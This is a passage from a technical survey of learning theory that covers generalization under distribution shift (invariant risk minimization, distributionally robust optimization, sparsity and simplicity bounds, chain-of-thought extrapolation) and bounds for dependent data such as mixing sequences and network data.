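| IRM with the condition on the slope | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training at test because it picks the solution with the lowest training loss. The original definition avoids this by requiring the right expected label for each output separately, rather than only the right overall scale. The example also has limits. All three predictors have the same sign as the shape, so as classifiers they misclassify the same 10% of examples and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained a standard network on a matching version of Colored MNIST, the practical version of the method did about as well as ordinary training, and on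 the original Colored MNIST it did much better.

Even under its full definition, IRM can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. In another example, two invariant predictors each rely on a different input. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50, because its input varies less in some environments and is less informative there. If the second does better in the training environments, IRM selects it, even though the first has the lower worst-case loss.

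In finite samples, noise makes even a truly stable relation look slightly different in each environment, so a condition that must hold exactly may rule out everything except a constant prediction. A moderate penalty can avoid this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to set its size.

### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization fixes a set of possible test distributions and minimizes the highest risk over that set, rather than looking for stable features. The risk under any distribution in the set is then at most this highest risk.

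Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use all distributions within a radius ρ of the training distribution. One of their distance measures is half the variance of the density ratio, so 2ρ = V² − 1, where V² is the second moment of the importance weights. For a predictor with training risk p under 0-1 loss, the highest risk within the radius is

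p + √(2ρ·p(1 − p)),

or 100% if the formula exceeds that. In the earlier example where a region grows from 1% to 50% of inputs, V² was about 25 and the training risk 0.5%. The worst-case risk is then 35%, compared with an actual test risk of 25%. The larger number also covers changes in the labeling rule, which importance weighting doesn't. But the set includes only distributions whose inputs can occur in training, so no radius covers the yellow pixel.

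Protection against larger shifts requires more data. Duchi and Namkoong consider distances that grow like the k-th power of the density ratio, where a smaller k admits more extreme distributions. The excess worst-case risk shrinks like n^(−1/2) for k = 2 and like n^(−1/5) for k = 1.25, and no method can improve these rates. With 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess is about 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.16 for k = 1.25. The robust predictor also usually performs somewhat worse on average. Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose the distance and the radius.

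If the training data come from known groups, a natural set of test distributions to consider is all mixtures of those groups. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the highest one. If a predictor's error rate is 2% in one group and 10% in another, its error rate on any mixture of the two is at most 10%.

This guarantee covers new mixtures of the training environments, but not environments outside those mixtures. In Colored MNIST, a rule that uses only color is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both. The worst-case method therefore selects the color rule, which is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. A user who suspects that color is unreliable can instead form four groups, one for each combination of label and color. The test environment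 is a mixture of these groups, so the guarantee covers it. IRM is meant to work without the user knowing in advance which feature is unreliable.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form groups this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In their Waterbirds data set, waterbirds appear mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair color is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, contradictions often contain words such as "never". The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

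| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Worst-group loss, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Worst-group loss, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, a large network fits nearly every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in all groups and worst-group training has little left to improve. The errors appear only on new data. Stopping early keeps the network from fitting every example, so training has to trade off loss in one group against loss in another. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image tasks, but not on MultiNLI. Neither remedy helps the worst group when the network minimizes average loss, because training then favors the common groups over the rare ones. Switching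 from standard training to worst-group training with early stopping lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 94.8% to 91.8% on CelebA.

The guarantee concerns the true risk in each group, which is hard to estimate from few examples. The rarest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training examples. Even for a single predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees only that the measured error rate is within 18 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence.

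### How far does invariance carry over?

*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) treats stability as a matter of degree. A feature's variation is the largest distance between its distributions in any two environments, given the label. Its informativeness is how far apart its distributions are for different labels. The paper assumes that there is an expansion function s such that any sufficiently informative feature with variation v across the training environments has variation at most s(v) across all environments. The function must approach zero as v does, so informative features that are almost stable in training are also almost stable across all environments.

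For a classifier that is linear in its features, the worst risk over all environments exceeds the worst training risk by at most a constant times s(v), where v is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the features. Ye and colleagues also construct problems in which even the best classifier with that variation has a gap between these two risks proportional to s(v), so no one can improve the bound in general. The bound for nonlinear classifiers is weaker, and it loosens as the number of features grows.

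In Colored MNIST, the variation of shape, measured by total variation, is 0 across all environments. The variation of color is 0.1 across the training environments and 0.8 once the test environment is included. An expansion function must therefore have s(0.1) of at least 0.8, which guarantees almost nothing about how a predictor that uses color will perform in the test environment. If color had matched the label equally often in both training environments, its training variation would have been 0 and no expansion function could exist.

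Training data don't determine the function s. Ye and colleagues measured about two million network features on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. They found a suitable s after excluding features with informativeness below 0.15, but they needed data from the unseen environments to plot it. The same bounds motivate later methods such as *HYPO* (2024) to reduce variation within each class, though s limits how much this helps.

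Kamath and colleagues identify an assumption under which invariance across the training environments extends to new ones. Suppose a few parameters describe each environment, and inputs and labels have finitely many possible values. If the probabilities of those values are merely continuous functions of the parameters, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough to identify what is invariant in other environments. If the probabilities are analytic functions, which are fully determined by their values in any small region, then almost any two training environments are enough under the original definition of IRM. This explains why two environments identify the invariant predictors in the two-bit example. Real environments such as hospitals or countries may not vary this smoothly.

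Recent work also asks how many environments are enough. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) proposes a tight characterization in terms of a "domain shattering dimension". *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) considers predictors that may output several candidate labels. Without restrictions on the environments, the relevant VC dimension is infinite and the usual route to a guarantee fails. If the environments share enough structure and the training environments are a random sample of them, then for linear predictors with K labels and dimension d, a number of environments of order

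K²(d + ln(K/δ))/ε²

is enough to generalize to within ε with probability 1 − δ. For two labels, d = 10, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 5,500 environments, leaving out constants.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tries to identify from the data which kind of invariance holds, instead of assuming one, and gives identification results and bounds for new environments. However, its experiments again used the invariance penalty strength that gave the best accuracy in the test environment.

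## Can a preference for simple rules explain success on inputs never seen in training?

Invariance methods need labeled data from several environments. A guarantee based on the form of the learned rule may need only a single training distribution. Aaronson and colleagues use the fact that changing a feature can't affect a rule that doesn't use it. For example, a classifier that doesn't use the top-left pixel gives a photo the same label whether that pixel is red or yellow.

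### Rules that use few features

They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse and that the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules that use one fixed set of k features. The theorem needs a number of training examples of order

[(d + k·ln(n))/ε]·ln(1/(δε)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the examples then has a test error of at most ε, provided that the training and test distributions agree on the features that f or h uses. All other features may change in any way, so the two distributions need not overlap.

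The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. There are at most 2k such features, and their joint distribution is the same in training and at test, so h and f disagree equally often in both. The classical VC theorem limits how often they disagree in training.

If rules on a fixed set of k features have VC dimension d, allowing any k of n features raises it to at most 4d + 10k·ln(n). The k·ln(n) term arises because there are at most n^k ways to choose the features. For linear rules with k = 10, the bound is about 735 with a thousand features and 1,430 with a million. Linear rules that may use all million features have a VC dimension of 1,000,001.

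The guarantee may not apply even when the two distributions agree on the features the true rule uses. In the pixel example, the true rule x uses only the animal, and cats may be equally common in both distributions. If k = 2, the learner may still return x XOR y, which also uses the pixel, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for yellow pixels. The guarantee does cover them if k = 1, because the learner can't return x XOR y.

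The agreement must also hold for the joint distribution of the features that h and f use. In the earlier example by Johansson and colleagues, each variable kept its own distribution and only the relation between their signs changed, yet a rule based on the wrong variable was always wrong at test. A user can check the agreement for h's features with unlabeled test inputs, but usually doesn't know which features f uses.

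Approximate agreement costs more data. If r is the weight ratio on the relevant features, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/r. If no sparse rule is perfect, the learner picks the one with the lowest training error, and its test error is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training risk of any k-sparse rule and λ is the joint error. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time in both distributions, the bound is 30% plus ε for r = 1 and 60% plus ε for r = 0.5.

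### When the choice of coordinates is arbitrary

Sparsity depends on the coordinates, because a rule that uses one feature may use all of them after the input space is rotated. Aaronson and colleagues also study subspace juntas, rules of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the n features to k weighted sums. For example, the average brightness of a photo involves every pixel but is one weighted sum. The same guarantee holds if the two distributions agree on the weighted sums that f and h use.

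The sample bound gets worse because there are infinitely many directions to search. Even a single fixed g can give an infinite VC dimension, for instance if it alternates between 0 and 1 on successive unit intervals. If a fixed number of polynomial inequalities defines g, the VC dimension is finite but can grow in proportion to the number of features n instead of ln(n). With a million features, the VC dimension is about a million for thresholds on one weighted sum of the features, compared with at most 146 for thresholds on a single feature.

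The argument against x XOR y also fails for subspace juntas. That rule outputs 1 exactly when x + y = 1, so if g can be the indicator function of an interval, x XOR y depends on a single weighted sum, just as x does.

### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested the link between sparsity and shift by using 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained on California and tested on Texas, using only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. Of the 711 columns in the data, 287 came from the features normally used for this task. The rest were not necessarily relevant to income.

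The model was logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. A weaker penalty leaves more features active. The experiment tested 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the California data into training and validation sets. The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy in percent, the average of the accuracies on people above and below the income threshold.

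| Active features | California validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 42 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
| 702 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

As the number of active features rose from 102 to 702, accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5 points, but validation accuracy in California barely changed, so the California data did not reveal the drop. Most of the drop came after 604 features, where the penalty was very weak. The last weakening of the penalty added only about one active feature but lowered accuracy in Texas by another 1.7 points. The size of the weights therefore probably matters as well as their number.

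Denser models also used features that differed more between the states. The largest difference among active features began to rise at around 100 features, about where accuracy in Texas peaked. But Aaronson and colleagues caution that they compared features one at a time, while the theorem requires joint agreement, and that they don't know which features the true rule uses. They describe the result as an association between sparsity and performance under shift.

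### Building a new task from familiar steps

A long calculation can be new even though every step in it is familiar. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, use this to bound the error of language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. In their setting, a task has T steps. At each one, the same predictor reads the current state and writes k tokens (pieces of text). The training data contain examples of every kind of step but no complete task. If B is the largest possible loss on one token, then

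final risk ≤ (B·k/ln 2) × (sum of the T single-step risks).

The proof uses the fact that the model is on the correct path until its first mistake. If it makes no mistake, its final loss is the loss on an ordinary last step. If it writes a wrong token, it gave the right one a probability of at most 50%, so the average loss on that step was at least (ln 2)/k. The final loss can't exceed B, which gives the factor in the bound. The argument is simpler for error rates, because if each of nine steps is wrong 1% of the time, at most 9% of the answers are wrong.

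With n examples of each step, learning from a finite sample adds a term of order k·√(T/n), up to logarithmic factors. Analyzing the steps separately would give k·T/√n, but the steps share one predictor, so their examples can be pooled. For T = 9, n = 10,000 and k = 1, pooling reduces the term from 0.09 to 0.03. Liang and colleagues also construct tasks in which the single-step risks add up, so the sum in the bound is unavoidable in general.

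The bound assumes that the states in the long task have the same distribution as those in the single-step training data. Otherwise, each step adds a discrepancy term to the bound. This term seems to matter in the experiments, where the language model Qwen3-4B learned to apply operations such as reversing and rotating to strings of symbols. After training on single steps only, it solved 91.8% of three-step tasks but 22.3% of nine-step tasks. If every step failed independently and at the same rate, 91.8% on three steps would imply about 77% on nine. The longer tasks probably led the model to states unlike those in its training data.

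A model trained to write out intermediate steps on three-step tasks reached 79.3% accuracy on nine-step tasks, compared with 5.1% for a model trained to answer without them. The written steps also had to contain all the information required for the next step. When Liang and colleagues removed the record of the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

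### Extrapolating smooth functions

If the goal is to predict a number, smoothness can support predictions outside the training range. An analytic function's values in that range in principle determine it everywhere, as in Kamath and colleagues' result on two environments, but noise limits how far one can extrapolate in practice.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, describe the trade-off between reducing test error and limiting noise for functions of one variable. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, the test inputs lie between −1.5 and 1.5, and the function is 1/(3 − x), which is analytic except at x = 3. A polynomial of degree n can achieve a test error of order n·(2.62/5.83)^n, but it may magnify noise in the data by a factor of up to n·2.62^n. The number 2.62 depends on the test range and 5.83 on the distance to the singularity. Leaving out constants,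 degree 4 gives an error of 0.16 and magnifies noise up to 190 times, while degree 10 gives an error of 0.003 but magnifies noise up to 150,000 times.

For functions of many variables, their main theorem guarantees a test error of order m^(1 − 1/p) from m training examples, up to logarithmic factors and a term for noise. The guarantee holds for every test distribution within a certain box around the training range, even one that produces no inputs inside that range. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives a faster rate but requires a smoother function or a smaller box. At one level of smoothness, for example, the error shrinks like 1/m if the box is less than 1.25 times as wide as the training range, and like 1/√m if it is less than 1.59 times as wide.

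Adcock and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The solutions of many physical equations satisfy it, but a yes-or-no label doesn't, because it jumps from 0 to 1. Their theorem also uses specially constructed polynomials or networks that depend on the size of the box. But the condition may be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 32 variables, a practical polynomial method that wasn't given the size of the box kept improving in a box 1.8 times as wide as the training range, although the theory predicted no convergence beyond about 1.34 times.

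### Which rules count as simple?

Aaronson and colleagues assume that the learner's world is already divided into distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. Their theorem can't justify one division over another, so it doesn't answer Goodman's point that simplicity depends on the language. The notebook page *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes a related objection to attempts to prove Occam's razor from generalization bounds, because the razor is a claim about truth and the bounds only concern performance.

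The choice of features is also a practical problem. No small set of pixels determines whether a photo shows a cat, so a sparse rule would have to use features the network has learned, which may also change with the top-left pixel. Aaronson and colleagues leave open how to find the relevant subspace, and nobody has shown that large networks learn sparse rules.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, assume that the true rule is the simplest one that fits the training distribution, according to a complexity measure fixed in advance. If every other rule that fits is more complex by at least some fixed gap, and some technical conditions hold, a learner that penalizes complexity has an excess test loss of order ln(n)/n, where n is the number of training examples.

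In one experiment, a small network trained to reproduce its input near four corners of a cube also did so near the other four. Networks trained to behave differently near those other corners had larger weights. This supports small weights as a measure of simplicity for that task, but copying the input is an unusually simple rule. If the intended rule had been one that behaved differently near the other corners, the same preference for small weights would have led to the wrong answer.

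Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied which rule a network learns when several fit its training data. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1 and each rule as a polynomial. For networks trained only in their last layer and for some linear networks, they proved that training approximately finds the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. Encoder-only transformers did the same in their experiments, while some other networks showed a weaker preference for low degree.

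In this notation, x XOR y is the product xy, which has degree 2. If y is always +1 in training, x fits equally well and has degree 1, so these networks would choose x, as we want. But if the true rule is xy and the training data include every combination except x = y = −1, the lowest-degree rule is x + y − 1, which gives −3 for the missing combination instead of 1. A preference for sparse rules wouldn't help, because both rules use two features.

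The errors can be much larger for rules that depend on many bits. Suppose the true rule is the product of five bits, and no training input has more than two bits equal to −1. When all five are −1, the lowest-degree rule gives 31 instead of −1. Abbe and colleagues use this kind of failure to explain why networks that learn such a rule on short problems often fail on longer ones.

The preference for low degree can also depend on how the data is encoded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied inputs that can take more than two values. When they encoded the values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, models in which only the last layer is trained still learned the lowest-degree rule. Neither these models nor transformers reliably did so when the values were encoded as ordinary integers.

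## What changes when the data points depend on one another?

A thermometer that takes a reading every second produces 1,000 readings in about 17 minutes, but they may reveal no more about the average temperature than five independent readings would. Suppose that each reading's deviation from the long-run average is ρ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. For estimating the average, n such readings are worth about

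n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones, or 5 if n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99. In experiments with data of this kind, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) found that the learning curves for different values of ρ coincide if this effective sample size replaces n.

Most of the bounds so far assume independent training examples but allow a different distribution at test time. The theory of dependent data usually keeps the distribution the same over time and lets each example depend on earlier ones.

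### Stationarity and mixing

A sequence is stationary if a stretch of any given length has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. It is β-mixing if the coefficient β(k) approaches zero as k grows, which means that the distant future is nearly independent of the past. Knowing the past may change the probabilities of events that depend only on what happens k or more steps from now. β(k) is the largest such change for a given past, averaged over all possible pasts.

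Suppose a machine has two states and switches between them with probability 1% at each step. After k steps, it is in its original state with probability ½ + ½·0.98^k, so β(k) = ½·0.98^k. This is 0.49 after one step, 0.07 after 100 and 0.003 after 250. The number 0.98 is the second eigenvalue of the matrix of switching probabilities, which *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses to compute effective sample sizes. Flips of a coin drawn from the bag with two biased coins never mix. Past flips reveal which coin was drawn, and this remains relevant to all future flips, so β(k) is ½ for every k.

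The related coefficient α compares the probability that a past event and a future event both happen with the product of their probabilities. Another coefficient, φ, uses the worst past instead of the average one. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) gives the relation 2α ≤ β ≤ φ, so φ-mixing is the strongest assumption of the three and α-mixing is the weakest.

### Cutting the sequence into blocks

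The proofs of VC and Rademacher bounds swap training examples for fresh ones. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) points out that this fails for dependent data, because changing one example would also affect the examples around it. Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, therefore compares the sequence with one made of independent blocks. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, used this technique to prove the first Rademacher bounds for dependent data:

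1. Cut the sequence into 2µ blocks of a consecutive points each, and set aside every other block. The µ remaining blocks have gaps of a points between them.
2. Imagine µ blocks that are independent of one another but have the same distribution inside as the real ones. Replacing the real blocks with these changes the probability of any event by at most (µ − 1)·β(a).
3. Treat the average loss on each block as one data point. The usual proof now applies to µ independent points, and the swaps exchange whole blocks.
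4. Do the same for the blocks set aside. The training error is the average over the two halves, so it can be far too low only if it is far too low on at least one of them. This doubles the correction to 2(µ − 1)·β(a).

For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

risk ≤ training error + 2R + √[ln(2/δ′)/2µ], where δ′ = δ − 2(µ − 1)·β(a).

R is the Rademacher complexity on µ independent points.

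Suppose there are 100,000 points and β(a) = exp(−a/20). Blocks of length 250 give 200 nearly independent blocks and a correction of about 0.0015. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.096, compared with 0.004 for 100,000 independent points. The complexity term is also larger, because a class can fit noise much better on 200 points than on 100,000. Blocks of length 100 would give more blocks, but the correction would be 6.7, and the theorem requires it to be less than δ = 0.05.

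Mohri and Rostamizadeh also give a version that estimates the complexity from the data, using one point per block. Its square-root term has a factor of 3 and is about 0.32 in this example.

The loss grows slowly with n if β(a) shrinks exponentially. For large neural networks trained by gradient descent on such data, *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) uses blocks of length (ln n)², which is about 130 for 100,000 points. Slower mixing causes a larger loss. For classes of finite VC dimension, Yu proves a rate of n^[−s/(1 + s)] if the mixing coefficients shrink slightly faster than n^(−s). With s = ½ the rate is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for independent data.

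Blocking is still popular because it works for many kinds of models. *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026) argues that this versatility makes up for the smaller effective sample, since the bounds hold for any learning algorithm.

### Losing less to slow mixing

One alternative uses the stability of the learning algorithm instead of the complexity of the hypothesis class. An algorithm has stability s if changing one training example changes the loss of the learned predictor on any point by at most s. In *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008), Mohri and Rostamizadeh use stability to handle a test point that comes soon after the training data. They remove the b training points closest to it, which changes the loss by at most b·s. A gap of b steps then separates the test point from the remaining data, and the dependence across that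 gap adds at most β(b) for losses between 0 and 1. If s = 0.00001, b = 250 and β is as above, the two terms add up to about 0.0025.

Limiting how much the training error fluctuates is harder. Under φ-mixing, the probability of a large gap still falls exponentially, but under β-mixing the proof needs blocks again. The algorithm must also use strong enough regularization, a penalty that keeps the predictor simple. If φ(k) shrinks like k^(−4), the penalty for m examples must be well above m^(−1/4), ignoring constants. For 100,000 examples, m^(−1/4) is about 0.056.

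In the blocking bounds, the number of examples needed is proportional to the mixing time, which is roughly how long the sequence takes to forget its past. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, proves a bound in which the mixing time is only added to the sample size. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that no two points are more than a distance of 1 apart, and that the loss at two points differs by at most their distance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

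risk ≤ largest training loss + 2D + φ(τ) + e·ln(1/δ)/(n − τ).

D is the average distance from an observation to the nearest one at least τ steps older, and e is 2.718. With n = 100,000, τ = 250 and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.00008.

The first two terms limit where the bound is useful. The bound uses the largest training loss instead of the average, so it suits predictors that fit nearly all the data, although Maurer has a version that tolerates a few outliers. D is small only for simple data. If the points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, D is of order n^(−1/d), which is 0.003 for d = 2 and 0.56 for d = 20. But a user can compute D from the sample.

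Maurer's bound is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about the mixing time. If the true mixing time is 100 steps longer than expected, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about 100 more observations with Maurer's bound, compared with about 10,000 more with a conventional bound of order τ/n.

### Learning from a single trajectory

Slow mixing helps with some questions, such as estimating ρ instead of the average temperature in the thermometer example. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for systems whose next state is a fixed linear function of the current state plus independent noise. With a single variable, the state is multiplied by a number a at each step, and the learner estimates a by least squares. The table gives the order of the error after 1,000 steps, leaving out constants.

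| True value of a | Behavior of the system | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | independent states | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | mixes slowly | 0.003 |
| 1 | never mixes | 0.001 |
| 1.01 | grows exponentially | 0.00005 |

When past noise fades slowly, it accumulates and makes the states large. At a = 0.99, their variance is about 50 times that of the noise added in one step, so the effect of a on the next state is easy to see. Bounds from a blocking argument get worse as mixing slows down, even though this effect becomes easier to see, and they don't apply at all to the last two rows.

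With several variables, the error depends on how strongly noise excites the system in the direction it affects least. Simchowitz and colleagues show that least squares is nearly optimal in many such cases. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) extends the result to systems whose next state depends on several earlier states.

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, go beyond linear systems. They assume squared loss and a true function in the hypothesis class, with noise that averages zero given everything that came before. In one of their cases, the expected squared distance between the least-squares estimate and the true function is at most

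8M + r² + B²·N·exp(−T/(8CG)).

M is a complexity term of the same order as for independent data, and T is the number of observations. N is the number of functions needed to approximate the relevant part of the class at a resolution r, which the user chooses. B limits how far a hypothesis can be from the true function. G measures dependence and is 1 for independent data. C is explained below.

Only the last term depends on mixing, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Suppose B = 1, N = 1,000,000, C = 10 and G = 100. The term is 3.7 at T = 100,000, which makes the bound useless, but 0.000014 at T = 200,000. After this burn-in period, the error bound is of the same order as for independent observations.

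C limits how concentrated a hypothesis's errors may be by requiring the average fourth power of the error to be at most C times the square of the average squared error. A hypothesis that is badly wrong only on very rare inputs violates this bound for any moderate C, and a slowly mixing sequence could easily miss those inputs. For a process with finitely many states, C can be 1 divided by the probability of the rarest state. With this bound, the proof needs only one direction of the usual comparison between true error and sample error, namely that a hypothesis with a large true error also has a large error on the sample.

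Without the assumption that the class contains the true function, the loss of effective sample size is unavoidable in the worst case, as shown by a lower bound from Nagaraj and colleagues that Ziemann and Tu cite. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss is smaller in many other cases.

Ziemann and colleagues keep the blocks but replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance of each block's total. Suppose 100,000 losses between 0 and 1 come in 400 independent blocks of 250, and the losses within each block happen to be independent too. For one fixed hypothesis and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality on the blocks limits the gap to 0.061, while Bernstein's limits it to about 0.015. If each block instead contains 250 copies of one example, the variance of its total is 250 times larger, and the data really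 do contain only 400 independent examples. For squared loss and suitable classes, Ziemann and colleagues extend this to all hypotheses at once. The main term of their bound depends on the correlations that affect the estimate, and the mixing time affects only smaller terms.

### Data on a network

Examples may depend on one another without being ordered in time. In a large US health study, students in grades 7 to 12 named up to 10 friends, and friends influence each other's behavior. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019) study such data in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*. The influence of example j on example i is the largest change in the distribution of i that a change in j can cause when all other examples stay fixed. The Dobrushin coefficient α is the largest sum of the influences on any one example, and Dobrushin's condition is that α < 1.

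Under this condition, the average of m losses between 0 and 1 satisfies

P(|average − expected value| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp[−(1 − α)·m·t²/2].

Suppose each of 10,000 students has 10 friends, each with an influence of 0.05, so α = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. With 95% confidence, the average loss of a fixed predictor is within 0.038 of its expected value, compared with 0.014 for independent students. An influence of 0.09 per friend raises the margin to 0.086. With an influence of 0.11, α is 1.1 and the guarantee no longer applies. Dagan and colleagues note that some networks just above the threshold are extremely dependent, so this limit isn't merely a weakness of the proof.

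Below the threshold, if every example has the same distribution as the test example, a class of VC dimension d needs about d/ε² examples for an excess error of ε. This is the same as for independent data, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on α. The proof uses learners that can reconstruct their hypothesis from a small subset of the training data. Fixing k examples changes, on average, at most kα/(1 − α) of the others, so the rest of the sample can still be used to test the hypothesis. This shows that some algorithm can learn from this many examples, but Dagan and colleagues need a stronger condition to bound the gap between training and test error for every hypothesis in the class.

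### Examples that share members

If 1,000 people each rate the same 1,000 films, the million ratings come from only 2,000 people and films. If a predictor's errors depend only on the person, the standard error of its measured error rate can be as high as 1.6 percentage points, the same as with 1,000 independent examples. With a million independent examples, it would be at most 0.05 points.

In ranking, the examples are pairs of items, so two examples that share an item can be dependent. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) handles this by dividing the examples into groups whose members are independent. For example, the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 items can be divided into 999 groups of 500 pairs, with no item repeated within a group, which gives an effective sample size of 500.

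High-arity learning theory studies predictors with several inputs, such as a person and a film. The VC₂ dimension, one measure of the complexity of a class of such predictors, is the largest d for which the class can label the cells of some d-by-d table in every possible way. The class of all rules that ignore the film and label each person arbitrarily has infinite ordinary VC dimension, since it can label any number of people in every way. But its VC₂ dimension is 1, because no rule in it can give two films different labels for the same person.

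*High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (Anderson and Towsner, 2026) defines versions of Rademacher complexity that approach zero exactly when such dimensions are finite. It uses them to prove that if the VC₂ dimension is finite and the table is large enough, a random half of the cells gives nearly the same average loss as the whole table, for every rule in the class at once. This lets a learner fill in missing ratings with rules that ignore the film, because it has seen about 500 ratings by each person.

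This doesn't help with new people, whose labels could be anything. A guarantee for them needs a stronger condition, such as finite slicewise VC dimension. This means that the rules about people have a finite VC dimension when we fix the film, and so do the rules about films when we fix the person. The rules that ignore the film don't meet this condition.

### Can one sequence show how fast it mixes?

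Using a mixing bound requires knowing how fast the data mix, which *Mixture of Online and Offline Experts for Non-stationary Time Series* (2022) calls hard to verify in practice. Maurer notes that even for processes with finitely many states, the amount of data needed to estimate the mixing time depends on the mixing time itself. Maurer says we have only "educated guesses" for continuous states.

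Suppose we observe the two-state machine for 1,000 steps and see 10 switches. If we know that both states are equally likely to switch, a 95% confidence interval for the switching probability runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Reducing β to 0.00001 then takes blocks of between 290 and 1,100 steps. If we see no switches at all, the probability is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a billion.

McDonald and Shalizi (2017), in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences*, try to avoid assuming mixing. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, whose long-run averages converge to the true expectations. A single trajectory comes from one of these ergodic processes, so someone who will only see one trajectory can assume ergodicity without loss of generality. They then state a theorem that, for stationary series with no mixing condition, the expected largest gap between risk and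 training error is at most twice the ordinary Rademacher complexity.

This can't be true in general. Suppose a series of 0s and 1s switches value once every billion steps on average, and the class contains only "always 0" and "always 1". A sample of 1,000 steps is almost certainly all 0s or all 1s, so one rule has no training error but a long-run risk of 50%. The gap is 0.5, while twice the Rademacher complexity is about 0.025. Ergodicity guarantees that averages converge eventually, but not within the available data.

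But the same rule is almost certain to be right at the next step. We don't need mixing if we compare each loss with its expected value given the past, rather than with the long-run risk. Each difference has an expected value of zero whatever came before, so for a fixed predictor the differences cancel out about as well as independent errors do.

### When the distribution drifts

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2015) use such conditional expectations to derive bounds for series that are neither stationary nor mixing, a theory they develop further in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (2018). Let L_t(h) be the expected loss of hypothesis h at time t given everything before t. The learner assigns each of the T past observations a weight q_t, and the weights sum to 1. The discrepancy is the largest value, over h in the class, of

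|L_(T+1)(h) − Σ q_t·L_t(h)|.

The expected loss at the next step is then at most the sum of the weighted training loss, the discrepancy, and terms for sampling error and the complexity of the class. The complexity measure is a sequential version of Rademacher complexity, suited to data that may depend on earlier events.

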